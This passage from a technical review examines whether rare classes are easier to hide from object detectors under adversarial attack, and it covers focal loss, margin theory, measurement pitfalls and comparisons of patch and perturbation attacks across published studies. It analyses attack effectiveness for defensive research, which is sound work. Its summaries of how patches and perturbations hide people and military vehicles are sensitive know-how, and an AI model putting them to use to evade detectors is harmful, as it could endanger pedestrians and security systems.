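Even the signs are hard to interpret, because the regression lets the effect of accuracy vary with confidence. The coefficient for accuracy alone therefore describes a target with a confidence of zero, but the experiment included no targets below 0.3. The regression implies that at a confidence of 0.9, all 4 positive effects become negative and Faster R-CNN's 3 negative effects become positive, so the counts of 5 and 4 are weak evidence about real targets. Accuracy is also a poor substitute for frequency, since rare classes such as buses can have high accuracy. Li and Shafto did not test the number of training examples as a factor.

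### Does focal loss explain RetinaNet's resilience?

RetinaNet resisted some of these attacks much better than the other one-stage detectors. The odds of a successful vanishing attack were less than a fifth of those for YOLOv3, and the odds of a successful mislabeling attack were about an eighth. This put RetinaNet close to the two-stage detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. Li and Shafto attribute this to focal loss, which reduces the weight of easy examples during training. If they are right, a method for dealing with imbalance also makes objects harder to hide.

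However, RetinaNet and both two-stage detectors used a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid network, which combines features from several scales, while YOLOv3 and SSD used different backbones. The shared backbone and pyramid could explain why the three detectors were similarly resilient, since the two-stage detectors are not known for focal loss. RetinaNet also lost this resilience in untargeted attacks, where it was about as easy to disrupt as YOLOv3.

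The attacks used each detector's own training loss, so focal loss changed both RetinaNet and the attack on it. Focal loss may have made the attack less effective without making the objects harder to hide. One could test this by training the same detector with and without focal loss, then attacking both versions by lowering the score directly.

Even if focal loss helps, it would not necessarily help rare classes in particular, because it doesn't address imbalance between object classes. In *Long-tail Detection with Effective Class-Margins*, Cho and Krähenbühl (2023) tested two one-stage detectors with focal loss on LVIS, and both still did much worse on rare classes than on frequent ones. ATSS reached an AP of 14.5 on rare classes and 31.8 on frequent ones, and FCOS reached 12.0 and 29.5.

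### How large a margin a rare class needs

Theory offers another reason to expect trouble for rare classes: with fewer examples, a class needs a larger margin to be equally reliable. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, work with a different margin from the hiding margin. For a training image, it is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The margin of class j, written γ_j, is the smallest value among its training images. With n_j examples in the class, its error on new images is, with high probability, at most about

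(1 / γ_j) × √(C / n_j)

plus a smaller term, where C measures how complex the network is. A class with 100 times fewer examples would need 10 times the margin to get the same value.

Margins compete with one another, because moving the boundary between two classes away from one brings it closer to the other. If the sum γ₁ + γ₂ is fixed, the best split minimises

1 / (γ₁√n₁) + 1 / (γ₂√n₂)

Setting the slopes of the two terms equal gives each class a margin proportional to n^(−1/4). COCO has 37 times as many images of people as of stop signs, so the margin for stop signs should be about 2.5 times as large as the margin for people. Ordinary training tends to do the opposite and leave rare classes with lower scores.

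This derivation assumes that the network classifies every training image correctly, that each class has the same kind of images in training and testing, and that all classes count equally in the test. The formula for the best split is exact only for two classes. Even then, it minimizes an upper limit on the error, and the real error may be far lower. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) relaxes the assumption that every training image is classified correctly. Its limit for two classes includes a penalty for training examples that fall short of the chosen margins. Larger margins increase this penalty but reduce the rest of the limit.

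Cho and Krähenbühl carry the idea over to detectors. For each class, they find the score that an object should exceed in training, based on the number of positive and negative examples:

γ⁺ = n_neg^(1/4) / (n_pos^(1/4) + n_neg^(1/4))

The target is 0.5 with 500 positives and 500 negatives, and rises to 0.76 with 10 positives and 990 negatives. Training a Mask R-CNN detector on LVIS with these targets raised AP from 10.6 to 19.7 for rare classes and from 29.1 to 31.1 for frequent ones. The derivation again assumes that the classifier can separate all the training examples. It also ignores box adjustment and the penalty for duplicate detections, and relies on an approximate link between AP and classification error.

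Both theories concern errors on undisturbed images, and their margins are differences in a network's output rather than changes to an image. Doubling a logit margin doesn't make an object harder to hide if the logit also falls twice as fast as the image changes. The theories show what margins training should aim for, but they do not cover b.

### When rare classes merge

Extreme skew could also remove the differences between rare classes. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied a simplified classifier with one group of common classes and one group of rare classes. Training can choose each image's features freely, within a limit on their average size, and the logits have no constant terms. As the imbalance ratio grows, the weights for the rare classes become more alike until they are identical, which the researchers call minority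 collapse. The classifier then gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the image shows.

They proved that the weights converge as the ratio goes to infinity. They found numerically that the weights become identical at a finite ratio, and confirmed this in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, two sets of small pictures with ten classes each. In further tests with five or six examples per rare class, accuracy on those classes was poor at a ratio of 1,000.

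In a detector with softmax, collapse could hide objects without an attack. If seven rare classes always have equal probabilities, none can score above 1/7, or about 0.14, so a threshold of 0.3 would exclude them all. This limit would not apply to a detector with a separate sigmoid for each class, because those scores don't have to add up to 1. Partial collapse in detectors is plausible, since the rarest LVIS classes have weights close to zero, which would make them nearly identical. But collapse has been shown only in classifiers that give each image a single label. Fang and colleagues remark that attacks would make the problem worse for collapsed classes, but they did not test this.

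### Resisting attacks may take more examples

A detector may have enough examples of a class to find its objects but too few to keep finding them under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) show how this can happen in a simple model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each image is a list of d numbers, and there are two classes, whose average images are θ and −θ. Each entry of θ is about 1 in size, and individual images differ from their class's average by random noise of about d^(1/4) per entry. A single entry does little to distinguish the classes, but using all the entries together, a classifier trained on one example can get 99% of new images right.

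The attacker can add up small effects as well. After n examples, the classifier's estimate of each entry of θ still contains noise of about d^(1/4) / √n. An attacker who may change every entry by up to ε can exploit this noise across all d entries, for a total effect of roughly ε × d × d^(1/4) / √n. The evidence for the correct class adds up to about d. For the evidence to win, n has to be larger than about

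ε²√d

For the same ε, training on images with four times as many pixels would require about twice as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no training method can do much better in this model.

Their model has two equally common classes, noise that follows a normal distribution, and an attacker who can change every pixel. Applying its result to a rare class therefore assumes that the number of examples in each class matters in the same way as the total. The result also depends on the kind of image. In a second model, where every pixel is either 1 or −1, a classifier that rounds each pixel before using it needs no more examples to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

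Experiments with image classifiers showed a similar pattern. As the researchers added training images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy, which is the share of images the classifier still gets right under attack. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist attacks reached about 87% ordinary accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy, even though it classified its training images almost perfectly under attack.

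Later theory shows that how many extra examples a classifier needs to resist attacks depends on what one compares. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), training on worst-case changes can require arbitrarily more examples than ordinary training, but in some cases the difference disappears if the classifier has to resist most changes rather than all. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, with the best possible learning method, resisting attacks requires at most a constant factor more examples, if one considers the hardest possible data for each task.

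The 2026 result is consistent with the simple model. On the hardest data, classifiers that add up weighted evidence from d entries already need a number of examples proportional to d for ordinary accuracy. That is more than ε²√d, the number needed to resist attacks in the model of Schmidt and colleagues. Their data are unusually easy to classify without an attacker, which is why resisting attacks requires additional examples there. Rare classes with a distinctive appearance, such as buses, might similarly need few examples to be detected but more to resist attacks.

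### From frequency to hiding

The chain from training frequency to hiding has links with very different support:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer examples lead to lower scores | Measured in detectors, with support from an experiment that removed COCO training examples |
| Lower scores go with easier hiding | Measured in five detectors, without controlling for size or visibility |
| Fewer examples change the slope b | Inferred from small classifier weights |
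| Fewer examples call for larger margins or more data to resist attacks | Derived in simplified models, with some tests on image classifiers |
| Fewer examples make objects easier to hide | Inferred from the other links |

The argument is weakest on the slope, b. Rarity probably reduces g, but if it reduces b by a larger factor, objects of rare classes could be harder to hide than those of frequent ones. Small weights alone would not normally have that effect in a detector with sigmoid scores. If the rest of the network is unchanged, they make an object easier to hide whenever a box without useful features would score below the threshold. Poorly learned features, however, could raise or lower the slope. For example, a detector that recognises vultures by the branch they sit on might be easily fooled by a change to the branch but not by a change to the bird. Measuring g and b for the same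 class before and after removing some of its training examples would show which changes by the larger factor.

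## How to measure how easily a class is hidden

Suppose a test set contains 200 objects of a rare class and 1,000 of a frequent one. The detector finds 80 of the rare objects in the clean images, and 20 of those 80 after an attack. It finds 900 of the frequent objects, and 450 of those after the attack. Which class is easier to hide depends on the measure:

| Measure | Rare class | Frequent class |
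|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 60 of 80, or 75% | 450 of 900, or 50% |
| Fall in recall | 40% to 10%, or 30 points | 90% to 45%, or 45 points |
| Share missed under attack | 180 of 200, or 90% | 550 of 1,000, or 55% |

The attack success rate is the share of normally detected objects that the attack hides. The fall in recall is the share of all objects that the attack newly hides, so it measures the harm the attack adds. The share missed under attack also includes objects the detector would have missed anyway. This last figure would matter most to a pedestrian, since being missed is equally dangerous with or without an attacker.

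### Objects that need no attack

An attack can't hide an object that the detector already misses. If such objects counted as successes, an attack that did nothing would "hide" 60% of the rare class and 10% of the frequent one. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts only objects that the detector finds in the clean image. So does *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a test that places computed patches on photographs of more than 14,000 traffic signs. In that test, a Faster R-CNN detector missed 50.5% of signs on average with a small patch. The attack success rate was lower, at 39.2%, because the detector missed 20.2% of signs without any patch.

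Leaving out these objects understates the problem for rare classes. In the worked example, the detector misses 120 rare objects without an attack, twice as many as the attack hides. The exclusion also makes the comparison uneven, because it compares the most visible 40% of rare objects with the most visible 90% of frequent ones.

The success rate can even fall as a class becomes easier to hide. Suppose a class has 50 clear test objects, with logits 6 units above the detection threshold, and 50 obscured ones, with logits 1 unit above it. An attack that lowers every logit by 3 hides only the obscured objects, so its success rate is 50%. Then suppose that training with fewer examples lowers every logit by 2. The detector now misses the obscured objects without an attack, and it still detects the clear ones after the attack because their logits start 4 units above the threshold. The success rate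 drops to 0%, although every object is closer to the threshold or already below it.

One solution is to record the smallest change that hides each object and enter zero for objects that the detector misses anyway. In this example, the average falls from 3.5 units to 2, which correctly shows that the class has become easier to hide. A curve of recall against the size of the change gives the same information and starts at the clean recall. An attack finds only an upper limit on the smallest change, though, because a better attack might need less.

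Attack success rates also don't count objects that an attack makes easier to find. Hingun and colleagues trained DINO, a transformer-based detector, on images with patches. It missed 6.1% of signs without a patch and 1.1% of signs with a small one, while the attack success rate was 0.1%. They suspect that the detector overfit to the patches it saw in training.

### Attacks that are too strong or too weak

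A very large perturbation budget can hide nearly every object, so differences between classes don't show up (a ceiling effect). In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.3, an object scoring 0.45 needed a change of 0.65 units and one scoring 0.9 needed 3.0. A budget of 0.5 hides neither object and a budget of 5 hides both, so only a budget between 0.65 and 3.0 reveals the difference.

When Hingun and colleagues put two 10-by-20-inch patches on synthetic signs, attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against three ordinary detectors, which leaves little room for differences between classes. A single 10-by-10-inch patch on real photographs succeeded only 28% to 39% of the time, which leaves far more. Too few attack steps can cause the opposite problem, a small effect on every class, which would make it hard to tell which class is easier to hide. Nguyen and colleagues limited attacks to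 10 steps, and a patch attack that normally takes at least 1,000 steps lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN by only 6.4%.

The same nominal budget can also allow different amounts of change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that alter the whole image. In one attack, a setting of 30 meant that no pixel could change by more than 30 on a scale of 0 to 255. In another, it limited only the change made in a single step, and the largest change in the finished images averaged 56. A patch of fixed size covers a larger share of a small object than of a large one, so classes of small objects may look easier to hide for that reason alone.

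### Few objects, wide intervals

A class that is rare in training is often rare in the test images too. If an attack hides 7 of 10 objects, the success rate is 70%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate p among n objects, its 95% limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

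| Hidden | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

Here n is the number of objects that the detector finds in the clean images. At 40% recall on clean images, it takes 25 test objects for the detector to find 10. Distinguishing a 75% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable reliability takes almost 60 detected objects per class, or about 150 test objects at that recall.

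Most sign classes available to Hingun and colleagues had fewer than 10 examples. They needed enough signs of each class both to compute a patch and to test it, so they kept only the 100 most common classes. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the classes most useful for studying rarity.

The formula assumes that the objects are independent, so the interval is too narrow if several come from the same scene. *CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on a backdoor attack, has this problem in its test, where the success rate is the share of video frames containing the trigger in which the detector misses the person. A hundred frames of one person are much weaker evidence than a hundred people. Similarly, if an attacker computes a single patch for each class, the detector may do worse on one class only because the patch for that class turned out well. Repeating the computation from different starting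 points would show how much the result varies.

### One threshold for every class

A rare object with a low score is easy to hide only if that score is close to the threshold. If the class of the object scoring 0.45 had its own threshold of 0.0375 instead of 0.3, hiding the object would take 3.0 units, as much as hiding the one scoring 0.9. But the lower threshold would probably cause more false alarms.

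A single threshold for all classes is appropriate for testing a system that uses one. But a threshold chosen with a measure that pools all objects will mostly suit the frequent classes. To find out whether anything besides low scores makes rare objects easy to hide, one can set a separate threshold for each class so that all have the same clean recall. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence against patches that hide objects, similarly reports false alerts at fixed levels of clean recall. In the worked example, raising the frequent class's threshold until its recall was also 40% would let us compare the highest-scoring 40% of each class.

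AP doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it ignores how high the scores are, so it can fail to reveal an attack that hides a whole class.

### What an average does to rare classes

Pooling the objects in the worked example gives an attack success rate of 510 out of 980, or 52%, close to the frequent class's 50%. Averaging the two class rates gives 62.5%. If the attack hid all 80 rare objects, the pooled rate would rise by only 2 points and the class average by 12.5.

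mAP also averages over classes, so a class with five test objects counts as much as one with five thousand, which may make the result noisy.

Winter and colleagues report mAP alongside two measures that give frequent classes more weight. One, AP_loc, is the AP after merging all classes into one, so it ignores mislabeling. The other, the classification success ratio (CSR), is the share of all objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. Two attacks on YOLOv3 changed places depending on the measure:

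| Attack | Fall in AP_loc | Fall in CSR |
|---|---|---|
| CAA, which aims to change labels | 52.1% | 67.8% |
| OSFD, computed on Faster R-CNN, which disrupts features | 70.0% | 42.8% |

This reversal mostly concerns the kind of error, since both measures depend on object counts. It still matters for rare classes because a detector under attack may label a tram as a bus, which resembles it and is more common in many training sets. If a test counts this as hiding, trams will look easier to hide than if it counts only trams with no box. Hingun and colleagues count a wrong label as a success, which makes sense for traffic signs because a car that mistakes a stop sign for another sign may not stop.

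### What published tests count

Papers use the name "attack success rate" for different quantities. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) calculate it as one minus the ratio of the score under attack to the clean score, where the score can be recall or mAP. They prefer recall because it directly measures missed objects. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors, counts images instead of objects. Other papers use a different name, such as "disappearance rate" in *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022).

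| Source | What the main figure for hiding measures |
|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Share of objects found in clean images that the detector no longer finds |
| *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* | Share of all objects without an overlapping prediction above 0.5 confidence |
| Lian and colleagues | Relative fall in recall or mAP |
| *DETOUR* | Share of images in which the detector finds no object of the chosen class |
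| *CIS-BA* | Share of video frames in which the detector misses the person |

Counting successes by image can make one class seem easier to hide than another when the two are equally easy to hide. Suppose an attack hides each object with a probability of 75%, independently of the others. If every object of the class has to disappear, the attack succeeds on 75% of images with one tram but on fewer than 6% of images with ten cars. If one missing object is enough, as in the pedestrian test by Xu and colleagues, it succeeds on almost every image with ten cars, so cars seem easier to hide than trams.

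In their 2024 comparison, Nguyen and colleagues left out the fooling rate, or success rate, because papers define it so differently. They used the percentage fall in mAP and reported it by object size, but not by class. In one of their tests, an attack computed on other detectors lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector by 27% for small objects and 13.5% for large ones. Percentages may exaggerate this gap, because detectors usually start with a lower mAP on small objects. A 5-point fall is 25% of an mAP of 20 but about 8% of an mAP of 60.

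Winter and colleagues confirmed two years later that success rates still differed from paper to paper. Their shared measures make attacks easier to compare, but they don't report results by class either. Both studies therefore provide much evidence about which attacks and detectors are strong, but almost none about whether rare classes are easier to hide.

Results for different classes are comparable only if the same attack is used on each class. Lian and colleagues found that physical attacks lowered recall by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for people. They attribute the gap to differences in the attacks, because those on vehicles often accounted for the object's three-dimensional shape, while those on people mostly used flat patches. The choice of images also matters. Hingun and colleagues measured attack success for each class of sign and found no clear relationship between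 the results on synthetic signs and those on real photographs.

### An experiment that isolates frequency

To isolate the effect of rarity, an experimenter could start with a dataset in which several classes have many examples. They would train one detector on the full dataset and others on copies in which a different class has been cut to, say, a tenth or a hundredth of its examples. They would then test all the detectors on the same images. If the reduced class were trams, each test tram would have the same size, shape and surroundings for every detector, so the experimenter could compare the smallest change that hides it from the detector trained on all the trams with the smallest change that hides it from a detector trained on fewer.

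Deleting only the tram labels leaves the trams in the training images as background, and the detector learns to ignore them. Deleting whole images also removes the cars and people in them, but replacing those images with similar ones without trams would keep the other classes' counts roughly constant. When only a few trams are left, the result may depend on which ones they are, so each level of thinning needs several random selections. The backbone's pretraining data should also contain few trams, or the class would not really be rare.

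Keeping the attack fixed means using the same method, budget and number of steps, but computing the changes separately for each detector. Otherwise, the test would largely measure how well an attack carries over from one detector to another. Winter and colleagues tested a hiding attack on two implementations of YOLOv3. It lowered mAP from 78.7% to 17.2% on the implementation it was computed for, but only from 75.8% to 66.9% on the other.

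The last step is to exchange which class is rare. Suppose the median change needed to hide an object came out as follows:

| Training set | Trams | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| Few trams, many buses | 2 | 6 |
| Many trams, few buses | 4 | 3 |

In the first row, trams are three times easier to hide than buses. Rarity explains only a factor of two, because thinning out either class halves the change needed to hide it. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from other differences between trams and buses, because trams are easier to hide by that factor whether both classes are rare or both are frequent.

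Repeating the analysis with thresholds that give each class the same clean recall would help explain the effect of rarity. If thinned-out classes were easier to hide only with a shared threshold, the likely cause would be their low scores. If they were still easier to hide at equal recall, the cause might be the features or how quickly their scores fall.

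## Attacks on detectors compared class by class

Some researchers have attacked detectors with the same method on several classes of object and compared the results. They used existing datasets, in which rare and frequent classes also differ in size, shape and surroundings. Such comparisons can show whether rare classes tend to be easier to hide, but not whether rarity is the reason.

### Five road classes in COCO

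Teli and Oh ranked five kinds of road object by how well a Faster R-CNN detector trained on COCO kept finding them under attack. For each class, they computed a universal perturbation, one faint pattern that an attacker can add to any image. They used at most 500 COCO training images per class, and only those in which the detector had found at least one object of that class before the attack.

A detection counted only if its confidence was above 0.7. The researchers recorded the share of images in which the detector still reported an object of the class, and the average number of such objects per image. They strengthened the attack by allowing larger pixel changes and by running more rounds of optimisation. In the table, rank 1 is the class hardest to hide.

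| Class | Training images | Rank, larger changes (both measures) | Rank, more rounds (objects) | Rank, more rounds (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 64,115 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 12,251 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Truck | 6,127 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Traffic light | 4,139 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Stop sign | 1,734 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The rank correlation between resilience and the number of training images is 0.9 for larger changes. For more rounds of optimisation, it is 0.7 when counting objects and 0.3 when counting images. With five classes, a random order would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time, 0.7 about 12% of the time and 0.3 about a third of the time. Much of the agreement comes from the person class, which ranks first throughout. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4.

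Teli and Oh give more weight to the size of the change, because it determines how visible the attack is. It is also closer to the smallest change that hides an object, which allows a fairer comparison between classes. The correlation of 0.9 is therefore the most relevant of the three. Still, stop signs moved from last place to second when the attack was strengthened and successes were counted in a different way, so the ranking depends heavily on the details of the test.

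### Crowded images and invented people

COCO images that include people contain four on average. If an attack counts as successful only when every object in an image disappears, classes that appear in groups look harder to hide. The average number of reported objects per image also depends on group size. If an attack hides 80% of all objects, this average falls from 1 to 0.2 for stop signs and from 4 to 0.8 for people. If the ranking compared these values directly, people would look harder to hide on both measures, even though the attack hides the same share of both classes.

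Traffic lights may have benefited in the same way, since they often stand in groups at a junction, while a stop sign usually stands alone. They outranked trucks despite appearing in fewer training images. However, counting objects instead of images would probably make traffic lights more frequent than trucks, and the ranking by size of change would then match the ranking by frequency exactly. The results can't separate these explanations, because a class with many objects per image has both more training examples and an advantage in the test.

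The measures also don't require a reported box to lie on a real object, so a false "person" box would count as a person whom the attack failed to hide. Detectors may be especially prone to reporting false people. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) tried to slow down YOLO detectors by flooding them with false boxes. They chose the class of these boxes in one version of the attack, while in the other they raised the score of whichever class already scored highest in each candidate box, which produced mostly people and chairs.

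Shapira and colleagues assume that this happened because people are the most common class in COCO and chairs the third most common. This is consistent with how detectors are trained, since in a box without a clear object, a frequent class tends to score higher than a rare one and so needs a smaller increase to reach the threshold. If frequency raises a class's scores everywhere, real objects of that class should be harder to hide and false ones easier to create.

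The researchers did not test this explanation, though, and COCO's second most common class is not one of the two that the attack favoured. They also concluded that an attacker could choose any class for the false boxes without weakening the attack. This suggests that any advantage frequent classes had was small compared with the strength of the attack.

Using training images may also have affected the ranking. Detectors fit their training images more closely than new ones, especially for classes with few examples, so stop signs could be easier to hide in new images than in this test. The effect is probably modest, since stop signs appear in 1,734 training images. The high threshold of 0.7 also magnifies relative differences in hiding margin. An object with a score of 0.98 has a margin of log(0.98/0.7) = 0.34, about five times the margin of log(0.75/0.7) = 0.07 for an object with a score of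 0.75.

A universal perturbation may also work better on some classes than others, because the same pattern is applied to every object. Stop signs look nearly identical, while people vary in pose, clothing and build, so a single pattern may work better on stop signs regardless of how many the detector saw in training. An attack computed separately for each image would avoid this problem.

### Four kinds of vehicle from the air

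In drone images, the class that is probably rarest did better than two others even before an attack. Van Etten trained a detector on four VisDrone classes and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single threshold:

F1 = 2 × correct boxes / (2 × correct boxes + false alarms + missed objects)

The score was 0.72 for cars, 0.59 for buses, 0.46 for vans and 0.43 for trucks. Buses are probably the rarest of the four, judging by how few appear in related VisDrone footage, so they should have scored lowest if frequency decided the order.

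The paper gives an error of ±0.06 for buses, much larger than for the other classes. This is almost certainly a misprint for ±0.006, because an error of ±0.06 for buses would make the error for the mean over the four classes larger than the reported ±0.003. The lead of buses over vans is therefore unlikely to be chance. The size and distinctive shape of buses probably made up for the shortage of examples.

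Van Etten then computed 24 patches and placed them on the vehicles. Each patch covered the same share of every vehicle, between 12% and 30% depending on the patch, so large vehicles did not benefit from having less of their surface covered. The patches lowered the mean F1 over the four classes from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.49, with an average of 0.38. Larger and more opaque patches generally lowered it more.

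The paper does not break these results down by class, so they don't show whether buses also held up well under attack. The mean would be 0.38 if every class lost 31% of its score, but also if the score for cars fell to 0.04 and the other three classes were unaffected.

Separate F1 scores for each class would still mix hiding with mislabelling. Some of the patches were designed to change a vehicle's class, for example from car to truck. Suppose a test contains 1,000 cars and 50 buses, and the detector finds all of them in clean images. If an attack then makes it label 5% of the cars as buses, F1 falls to 0.97 for cars and to 0.67 for buses, although the detector still finds every bus. AP can exaggerate the harm to a rare class in the same way if the mislabelled cars have high confidence scores.

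### Hiding the most frequent class

People are the most common class in COCO, yet researchers have repeatedly hidden them from detectors trained on it. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) computed patches from 10,000 COCO images of people and placed them on people in other images. It also tested plain grey patches to measure how much of the effect came from covering part of the body. The table shows AP for people, with each computed patch tested on the detector it was computed for.

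| Detector | No patch | Grey patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 17.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 82.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 |

The patches also worked in the physical world, though less reliably. The researchers photographed a person wearing sweatshirts printed with the patches at ten locations, and the best designs hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs. The same designs were much less effective against other detectors. Having many training examples therefore doesn't make a class safe from attack, but rarer classes could still be easier to hide.

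In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024) compared eight classes relevant to driving. Their patch is designed to hide an object only when a sound signal blurs the camera's image. They tested it on three detectors trained on COCO, and its overall success rate was 79% on Faster R-CNN, 94% on YOLOv3 and 92% on YOLOv5. People were the hardest class to hide from all three detectors.

This is better evidence that people are hard to hide than the ranking by Teli and Oh. Zhu and colleagues attached the patch to individual objects, chosen by size so that it covered about 20% of each, so crowded images and large differences in object size can't explain the result. But an attack counted as successful only if the detector also found the object when there was no blur. The success rate for people could therefore be low partly because the patch sometimes hid them even without the blur.

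The researchers also used the patch to create false objects, and cars were the easiest class to create. Cars are also common in COCO, so this roughly fits the idea that a class's frequency raises its scores everywhere. But if frequency alone determined the order, people should have been the easiest to create as well as the hardest to hide.

These differences mostly disappear when an attack is strong enough. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues attacked twelve transformer-based detectors on COCO by making faint changes across the whole image. A version of the attack designed to remove all detections lowered ViTDet's mAP from 54.9 to 0.9. Since mAP is the average over COCO's 80 classes, at most three could have kept an AP of 20 or higher. This ceiling effect leaves almost no difference between rare and frequent classes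 to measure.

### Class differences without skew

Classes can differ greatly even when a detector has seen equally many examples of each. van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, fine-tuned YOLOv3 on recordings of nine vehicles driving in circles at distances of 1 to 4.5 kilometres. Every vehicle and distance made up an equal share of the training images. The researchers then computed one faint pattern, to be added to the whole image, from recordings of two of the vehicles, a tracked infantry fighting vehicle and an SUV. They tested this pattern on the other seven. These are the results for ordinary daylight video:

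| Vehicle | Clean AP | AP under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propelled gun | 0.95 | 0.33 | 65% |
| Tank | 0.93 | 0.20 | 78% |
| Wheeled troop carrier | 0.92 | 0.41 | 55% |
| Wheeled scout car | 0.76 | 0.24 | 68% |
| Anti-aircraft vehicle | 0.75 | 0.11 | 85% |
| Pickup truck | 0.52 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Tracked carrier towing a gun | 0.07 | 0.01 | 79% |

The share of AP lost ranged from 55% to 96% across vehicles, although all were equally common in these training data. A difference of this size between a rare class and a frequent one is therefore not enough to show that frequency caused it.

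Vehicles with a lower clean AP tended to lose a larger share of it. The rank correlation between clean AP and the share lost was −0.71 in daylight video and −0.75 in nighttime infrared video, but close to zero in daytime infrared video, where the attack removed at least 93% of every vehicle's AP. The first two results fit Li and Shafto's finding that less confident detections are easier to disrupt, and the low accuracy here did not come from unequal numbers of examples. But there were only seven vehicles, and percentages exaggerate losses from a low starting point. In absolute terms, the tank lost 73 points of AP and the carrier towing a gun lost only 6.

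The detector started from weights trained on COCO, so its training data as a whole was not balanced. COCO has thousands of images with trucks but no class for tanks. If pretraining on similar vehicles protected a class, detection of the pickup should have dropped less than detection of the armoured vehicles, but it dropped the most. This may be because the attacker computed the pattern partly from the SUV, which looks more like the pickup than the other vehicles do. An object's resemblance to those used to compute the attack could matter as much as how often it appears in the training data.

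Some class differences reported in other papers don't concern hiding. In *TPatch*, Zhu and colleagues also attacked image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection whose classes are nearly equal in size. With one classifier, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time when the attacker's target label was "traffic light", but only 0.04% of the time when it was "trolleybus". These rates measure how easily images of other objects can be mislabeled as the target class, so a trolleybus could still be easy to hide.

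The best-known class comparison, in *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), has the same limitation. They put a small patch in the corner of an image to make a detector report one chosen class there and ignore everything else. The mAP of Faster R-CNN fell below 1 when the chosen class was "cow" or "tv", but only to 24.7 for "bike" and 33.5 for "boat". These results show which labels made the attack more effective, not which objects were easiest to hide.

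### Object size

The weaker attack with the "bike" label is still useful, because Liu and colleagues also report what happened to each of the 20 classes in the images. They used Pascal VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs. In their stronger attacks, most classes ended with an AP close to zero, which makes them hard to rank. The weaker one left clear differences:

| Class | Clean AP | AP under attack | Share kept |
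|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 76.6 | 41.1 | 54% |
| Sofa | 74.6 | 36.3 | 49% |
| Cat | 86.4 | 39.0 | 45% |
| Person | 78.6 | 23.0 | 29% |
| Potted plant | 47.7 | 9.3 | 20% |
| Boat | 64.5 | 11.0 | 17% |
| Bottle | 61.5 | 8.7 | 14% |

Person has by far the most examples of any class in VOC, but it ranked only 14th of 20 in the share of AP it kept. Objects in the top-ranked classes tend to fill much of a photograph, while bottles and potted plants are often small and in the background. Object size therefore explains this order better than frequency does. Moving the patch to random positions changed each class's AP by no more than about one point, so the order did not depend on where the patch was.

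Size doesn't explain every result. Traffic lights usually take up little of an image, but in Teli and Oh's ranking by size of change, they were harder to hide than trucks. Van Lier and colleagues also tested a pattern at different distances, after computing it from daytime infrared recordings at 1,500 metres. The same vehicles take up fewer pixels at longer distances, and clean AP fell from 0.86 at 1,000 metres to 0.10 at 4,500 metres. The attack removed 90% of AP at 1,000 metres, 78% at 2,500 metres and all of it at 4,500 metres. Vehicles were easiest to hide when they appeared very small, but over the shorter distances, the share of AP lost did not consistently rise as they got smaller.

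### Shape and the effect of covering

A patch can hide an object by covering the parts the detector relies on, even if the patch's pattern has no effect. How much this matters depends on the object's shape. Wu and colleagues tested patches computed for people, buses and horses on all 20 VOC classes and compared them with a plain grey patch. The table shows AP for five of the classes.

| Class | No patch | Grey patch | Patch for people | Patch for buses | Patch for horses |
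|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 77.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Television | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 | 29.5 | 35.3 |
| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Bus | 82.9 | 26.9 | 13.5 | 18.4 | 26.4 |
| Horse | 84.5 | 22.7 | 8.3 | 20.8 | 27.9 |

The grey patch lowered the AP of aeroplanes by 74.5 points, almost as much as the 75.5 points lost to the computed patch for people, so the large drop is not evidence that aeroplanes are especially vulnerable to computed attacks. For televisions, the grey patch accounted for 13.6 of the 63 points lost. Covering the middle of an aeroplane may hide most of what identifies it, whereas a television with a grey rectangle on it still looks much like a television.

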